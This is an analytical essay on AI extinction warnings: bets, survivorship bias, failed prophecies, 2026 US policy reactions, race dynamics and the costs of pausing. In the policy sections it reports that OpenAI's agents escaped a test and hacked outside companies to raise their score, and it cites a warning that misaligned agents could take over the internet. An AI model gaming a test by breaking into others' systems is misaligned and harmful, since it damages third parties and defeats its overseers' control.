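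Nine years later somebody else accepted the same terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid the AI safety campaigner Greg Colbourn $250, for $500 after inflation in 2030. Over less than four years, that is like borrowing at 19% a year or more. Any cheaper loan would be better for Colbourn, whatever he believes about AI, because he wouldn't have to repay a bank if the world ended either. In 2024 he had made a bigger bet of this kind, taking €10,000 for the campaign group PauseAI in return for about twice that at the end of 2027. He said that he couldn't get a bank loan without a steady income, and that he mainly wanted to show how serious he was. At the time he thought extinction by about the start of 2028 was nearly as likely as survival, which is the kind of forecast that a few years without a catastrophe can discredit.

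Caplan also says he has never met an AI "doomer" who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, which he thinks they would do if they believed their own claims. This argument works against people who are nearly certain of doom. But someone who sees a 10% risk over a decade still has a 90% chance of having to repay the loan, so the risk makes borrowing cheaper by only about one percentage point a year. People who think they can reduce the danger also have better uses for money than enjoying themselves.

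Bets on what AI will do to the economy are more informative, because both sides can expect to be around to settle them. In August 2026, MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), only growth above the previous peak counts, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't qualify. At these stakes, MacAskill's side profits on average only if the chance of such growth is above 20%. The United States last grew that fast while it was mobilizing for the Second World War.

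Karnofsky has a similar bet with Caplan that runs to the end of 2044. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but isn't sure whether for better or worse, while Caplan thinks it will spread slowly, as electricity did. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the change is large enough, and he has agreed to let Caplan judge. Both bets test whether AI will soon be powerful enough to have effects on that scale, as most of the alerts assume, but neither would settle whether AI is likely to kill people.

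### Nobody observes their own extinction

Palladium's list could never include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to add it. Tegmark and Bostrom raised this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* after people feared that an American particle collider might destroy the planet. Observers always find that their own planet has survived, however often other planets are destroyed, so the Earth's survival of natural hazards for more than four billion years doesn't show that such disasters are rare.

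Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age as evidence that avoids this bias. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such disasters happen to a planet less than once in a billion years. This is reassuring about black holes and vacuum decay, but it has no bearing on the risk from machines that people have only just learned to build.

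The astronomer Milan Ćirković showed how large the error can be in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let P be the chance that a certain disaster strikes during some period, and Q the chance that a species like ours comes through it. Among the species still alive afterward, the share with such a disaster in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to 9%. Survivors who take their own history as typical would think the disaster is less than a fifth as likely as it really is, and the error grows with the deadliness of the disaster.

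The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that survival can be evidence against a forecast of doom. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but should still suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, a person who hears in 2026 that everyone will almost certainly be dead by 2036, and who is alive in 2036, has seen something that the forecast made very unlikely. Philosophers still argue about cases like this, but if survival were never evidence, a forecast of a 95% chance of extinction per decade would be just as credible after a thousand years without one. Ćirković's correction matters most for the distant past, when nobody was around to hear a forecast and wait to see if it came true.

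The bias also disappears for disasters that leave many survivors. If a technology had killed a tenth of humanity, Palladium could have listed it, so the absence of such a case is real evidence.

### Warnings that prevent what they warn of

A disaster may also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so engineers warned that on January 1, 2000, computers would read the year as 1900 and fail. Programmers spent years repairing the code, which cost hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. The United Nations helped set up a center to coordinate the work, and American and Russian officers worked together to watch for false missile warnings. Very little went wrong, and many people decided that the alarm had been needless.

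The bug caused some serious failures. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer that hadn't been properly repaired miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down syndrome test results. But Italy, South Korea and Russia started repairs late, spent far less on them and also had few serious failures. This was partly because they depended less on computers than the United States did and could use software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. Most likely, the repairs prevented many failures but the predictions of collapse were exaggerated.

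There is better evidence of what the warning about the ozone layer achieved, because the damage became visible before governments had finished responding. Two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals. The concentration of the chemicals in the air then fell, and the ozone began to recover.

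Palladium includes pollution among its failed apocalypses and writes that "the normal operation of industry" was able to solve the problem. But the same passage notes that most wealthy countries made filters and cleaner processes compulsory in the 1970s. A case like this isn't a false alarm, because laws passed after the warnings made companies use the means they had.

People who issue alerts about AI can't yet claim much credit for preventing a catastrophe. The leading labs kept training stronger models after the 2023 letter, so a pause can't be the reason there hasn't been one since. To argue that some smaller measure prevented one, an advocate would have to identify a system that was dangerous enough to cause it.

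### What believers do when the date passes

Critics sometimes predict that AI alarmists will become more convinced when a predicted date passes and nothing happens. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954. Flying saucers were to rescue believers beforehand. According to the book, when neither came, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided publicity then began to seek it. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when the facts contradict a belief for which they have given up a lot. In his account, winning converts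 helped ease that discomfort.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed, and with UFO magazines of the time. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had sent a warning to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in a September 1954 magazine. The group broke up soon after the date passed. Within about a year, Martin told another magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on teaching about aliens for decades, and the 24 volumes her later followers compiled contain no defense of the prophecy.

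The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Its members regarded Riecken as a spiritual figure and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he made a sarcastic remark about one of Martin's messages and walked out. When he returned and said his doubts had gone, Martin brightened and wrote the message about the canceled flood. Another observer pretended that she too received messages from aliens.

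Kelly concludes that the psychologists knew their account was false. Baggio and Amouroux (2026) reply in *When Criticism Fails* that the notes don't prove this. They quote several occasions when Riecken denied receiving messages or declined to explain the prophecy, and they suggest that his outburst at about four in the morning came from boredom and fatigue. Their caution about motives is reasonable, but they accept that Kelly may be right about what happened. Even if the psychologists acted in good faith, that wouldn't make the group's behavior fit the theory.

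Researchers who later watched a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group after failed prophecies didn't find the burst of recruiting that Festinger had described, and in the Baha'i group both membership and enthusiasm fell. *When Rituals Fail* adds the case of the Millerites, American Christians who expected the world to end in 1844. Many left the movement when it didn't. Kelly's *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) reviews the published cases and finds that the most common outcome is the end of the group. Scholars had thought otherwise partly because groups that survive are easier to find and study. Groups that based their date on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than those that relied on one person's visions.

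None of these groups closely resembles AI forecasters, who mostly give a spread of dates and expect some of them to pass. Their concern also rests on trends that outsiders can measure, so it would probably outlast a missed year, and that wouldn't be a sign of delusion. Readers can check whether forecasters admit their misses. The AI Futures Project publishes grades for its predictions and has moved its dates in both directions. The person who posted the call for action on LessWrong retracted it within days, and Yudkowsky volunteered that he had lost two bets. But Garfinkel could find no place where Yudkowsky had addressed his failed nanotechnology forecast, and Musk has replaced one near date with another.

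Forecasters who openly set a new date after a miss should also reconsider how confident they are. If a forecaster repeatedly gives even odds of AGI within five years, and three such periods in a row pass without it, the forecaster has been either unlucky or overconfident. If the odds were right, the chance of three misses in a row was one in eight, and the chance of five would be one in 32. After five misses, the forecaster should give lower odds for the next five years unless there is strong new evidence that AGI is close.

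## What do alerts change in policy and in people's lives?

Politicians, companies and ordinary people have to decide how to respond to an alert before anyone knows whether it is right. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of the US Congress had called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's resignation. But several of the ideas they discussed were older than his post.

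| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI reveals that its AI agents escaped a test and hacked other companies |
| July 28 | Employees of leading AI companies publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" |
| Late July | Senate majority leader John Thune says he has been working on an AI bill "for quite a while" |
| September 3 | Axios reports on Senator Bernie Sanders's push to ban superintelligence |
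| September 4 | The lawmakers behind three state AI laws urge the labs to slow down together |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower AI development, and the heads of rival labs agree |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House |
| November 30 | Amodei outlines a law to slow the leading labs |

The July letter's signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, rather than for a slowdown itself. Their reason, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees had signed by the next day, according to Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

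A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into at least two companies to get a better score on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he felt the breach "viscerally", and that the company paused training new models. An incident like this can prompt employees to write letters and senators to write bills at about the same time, without the letters causing the bills. In their September letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the state lawmakers called models' recent behavior a "warning shot".

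### What Coxon's post added

Coxon's clearest effect was to get a wider range of people to speak up. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a broader reaction than after earlier warnings from lab staff, including from lawmakers who seldom say much about AI. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg reports that in Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour member of parliament proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

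There is less evidence that Coxon changed what politicians proposed. Cruz was working with Thune on the bill that Thune had mentioned in July, and Sanders had already been pushing for a ban. Elections were also eight weeks away, and the House had only four working days left before then. Its speaker planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centers. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later in September, but it has not become law.

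The warning also put some people off. A senior Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, but mainly so that other committees' staff wouldn't have to learn about it. By October, officials were complaining about the whole industry's warnings, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary".

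### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei called for slower progress four days after Coxon's post. He gave two other reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's escaped agents had shown what a more capable group of agents might do. Companies don't always give all their reasons, and Berkowitz (2026) suggests in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

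In November Amodei outlined legislation based on the idea. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main parts: compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next. The legislation would also let the government block training or releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

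David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. He argued that small companies can't absorb the fixed costs of such rules the way large labs can. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but all of it for one that earns $10 million. A law could exempt small companies, but safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify.

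In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to show they were sincere by slowing down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, everyone would know they were after regulatory capture. Amodei has since said that Anthropic postponed some releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks. That is some evidence of sincerity by Sacks's standard, although six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company in the lead.

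Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous and wants regulation, but he doesn't want Anthropic to set the pace while it is winning. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for the November plan outside Anthropic. Anthropic's biggest rivals were more receptive. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a global pact proposed by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen still found no new laws and no real enforcement.

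### Trump's changing statements

Trump largely dismissed the warnings at first, as WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) reported on September 11. Three days later, according to the Associated Press, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On September 29, he brought the heads of the leading companies together to sign a one-page accord that provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The same day, he ordered the government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

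In November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. About two weeks later, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His tone changed much more than his policy, which still relies on the companies to restrain themselves. His policy on China is a partial exception. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes his refusal in October, but Amodei notes that the White House had just agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

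### What the public thinks

In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

The second figure combines mild and strong concern, and the question gives no date or probability. People can also be concerned about something without considering it a priority, and hardly any Americans named technology as the country's top problem at the end of 2025. These polls also can't measure how much Coxon changed people's minds, which would require asking the same question before and after his post.

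### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but thinks they drew attention away from harms that need laws now, such as fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violations and political deepfakes. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who thinks claims about extinction may hide these dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

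Ball also thinks that such talk shifts the blame. News reports described OpenAI's agents as having "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that people had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. This is a good objection to the wording, but the incident is still relevant to the risk of losing control of AI, since careless engineering is one way that might happen. Ball adds in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate.

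The editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint in 2023, but neither the critics nor their opponents had much evidence about distraction then. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. Everyone then rated different dangers. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from the control group's.

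| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Clear after correcting for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
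| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Ratings for immediate harm were higher in five of the six comparisons, whereas distraction by the headlines would be expected to lower them. The exception was the impact rating in the second study, which was lower and narrowly missed significance after correction. That result didn't recur in the larger third study, and a simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

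This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people forget about fraud or bias. But participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the public heard about Coxon for weeks. People can also rate every danger highly, but a parliament has limited time to deal with them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

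The evidence is mixed on whether warnings about extinction lead institutions to neglect other problems with AI. President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 came after a spring full of such warnings, but it also covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt mainly with extreme dangers and one with threats to society such as discrimination. This doesn't prove that other work suffered, since an international summit may be a sensible place to discuss global dangers.

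Marcus thinks a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more whenever someone warns that AI will kill everyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains the recent boom more simply, arguing that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that the faster development that followed made people worry. This seems right about the years after 2022, but Marcus's argument is stronger for how the companies began.

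### When a warning starts a race

People who feared AI helped create two of the companies that now compete to build it, OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky's warnings had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding. He may have written this partly to tease an opponent, but DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Institute's conference.

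In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive lead has a reason to hurry and to neglect safety. The rival notices and hurries too. They suggested describing AI as a shared project that needs cooperation.

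Whether the wording matters depends on what each side wants. Suppose that two countries can develop AI slowly or race, and that the outcomes have these invented values for your country:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 10 | 2 |
| You race | 8 | 5 |

Racing ahead of a slow rival is worth less than going slowly together, because racing is dangerous. If q is the chance that your rival is racing, going slowly is worth 10 − 8q on average and racing is worth 8 − 3q. Going slowly is better if q is below 40%, and racing is better if it is higher. An alert that raises your estimate of q from 30% to 50% would therefore start a race, even though both sides would rather go slowly.

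If beating a slow rival is worth 12 instead of 8, racing is better whatever the rival does, and changing the language won't help. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios used for the labs in July. The payoffs themselves have to change, for example through a law that punishes racing. In the first game, it may be enough for each side to see that the other is going slowly. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants in the labs could confirm this.

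A warning about a rival can start a race. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, which helped lead to the American bomb project. In 1942 Germany gave up on building a bomb quickly. Allied investigators had largely established this by the end of 1944, but the Americans carried on. The original warning was still reasonable, because Germany did have a uranium program. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build AGI. ÓhÉigeartaigh replied in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of China making an all-out dash for superintelligence.

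Defenders of race language answer that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and companies would compete for customers even if countries didn't compete with each other. Sacks argues that if American labs slow down, foreign rivals that don't share their scruples will catch up. Amodei partly agrees, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China.

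That creates a problem for Amodei's own plan. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but in mid-2026 the best Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. Slowing down for a year therefore requires a much bigger lead or an agreement with China. Amodei wants both, by restricting exports of advanced chips and by seeking cooperation on safety. The rivalry is real, but treating it as unchangeable rules out the agreement his plan depends on.

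### Effects on individuals

Researchers know much less about how alerts affect people's lives. In a 2024 study in *Frontiers in Psychiatry*, 96% of 300 people who answered a questionnaire about AI expressed a fear of death. Most people fear death to some degree, so the high figure probably reflects the questions more than it reflects AI. The study also couldn't show whether anyone had become more anxious after hearing a warning.

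A survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates from the same year is more useful. Half worried that AI would harm their job prospects, and 40% thought the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same urgency as pandemics and nuclear war. A few students have acted on such fears. Forbes reported in 2025 that one had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared that AGI might kill her before she graduated. She found work in AI safety, so leaving may suit her even if her forecast is wrong.

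Giving up on saving for retirement is risky. Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he didn't put money aside for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. In January 2026 Musk told people not to worry about retirement savings, saying AI would make everyone rich. A 30-year-old who for either reason stops saving $5,000 a year for ten years and then resumes will have about $210,000 less at 65, assuming a 5% real return. Even someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of a 10% or somewhat higher risk over the decade would probably live to need the money.

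Older studies link fear of catastrophe to lower saving. In the 1980s the economist Joel Slemrod found that Americans had saved less in years when the Doomsday Clock stood closer to midnight. He later found lower saving in countries where more people expected a world war. These are correlations, and many other things affect saving. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study on fear of AI.

A few people who feared AI have threatened or committed violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a threat that the company linked to a former associate of the protest group Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a firebomb at Altman's home. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said the man had been carrying writings about AI's threat to humanity. Investigators have also connected six deaths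 between 2022 and 2025 to the Zizians, a small group with roots in the community that worries about AI. The dead included a landlord, a border agent and two of the group's own associates. None of the six worked in AI, so alarm about AI is a poor explanation for their deaths.

False alarms can also harm people who threaten nobody. In 2008 a 16-year-old girl in India killed herself, and her father said she had been distressed by television reports that the Large Hadron Collider might end the world. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and her family's account is the only evidence that the reports contributed. Coxon's post has been viewed well over a hundred million times and has led to very few known extreme acts, so such cases can't show how a typical reader reacts. But they are a reason for broadcasters to say how uncertain a warning is and what experts who disagree with it think.

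### The cost of a false alarm and of a missed one

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it, though many argue that it is small compared with the harm of a missed one. Alarm about GPT-2 delayed its full release by nine months, and the model turned out to be harmless. By contrast, Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Nobody was hurt in either case. But in 1976, US officials vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and several hundred of those vaccinated developed a rare paralyzing illness.

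A simple rule makes the comparison clearer. If a precaution costs C, and would prevent a fraction e of a disaster that would do damage L, it is worthwhile when the probability of the disaster is higher than

C / (e × L)

Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose such a takeover would cause $300 billion in damage, and a short delay would cost $10 billion and halve its probability. The delay is worthwhile if the probability would otherwise be above 10 / (0.5 × 300), or about 7%. If the delay cost $1 billion, the threshold would be about 0.7%.

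For extinction, the cost of delay can also be measured in lives. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a one-year pause that postpones the cures would cost 30 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would have to reduce the chance of extinction by

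30 million / 8 billion = 0.375 percentage points

to save as many lives as it costs. The table applies this to three estimates from earlier sections, which cover different periods.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of extinction from AI | Share of the risk a one-year pause must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | 10% within a decade | About 1/27 |
| Median AI expert in the 2022 tournament | 3% by 2100 | 1/8 |
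| Median superforecaster in the same tournament | 0.38% by 2100 | Nearly all of it |

People who agree on everything else can therefore reasonably disagree about pausing AI development. The case for a pause would be far stronger if we counted future generations, and somewhat stronger if we doubted that AI will cure diseases so quickly. But a pause that only some countries observe might not reduce the risk at all.

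The same arithmetic is a reason to try cheaper measures first. Outside evaluators and incident reports cost far less than a pause, don't delay any cures for long, and would show whether more drastic steps are necessary. They are worth having even if the danger is quite unlikely. But they aren't enough if Yudkowsky is right that clear evidence may come too late. People who agree with him have to argue for a pause before they can prove the danger is real.
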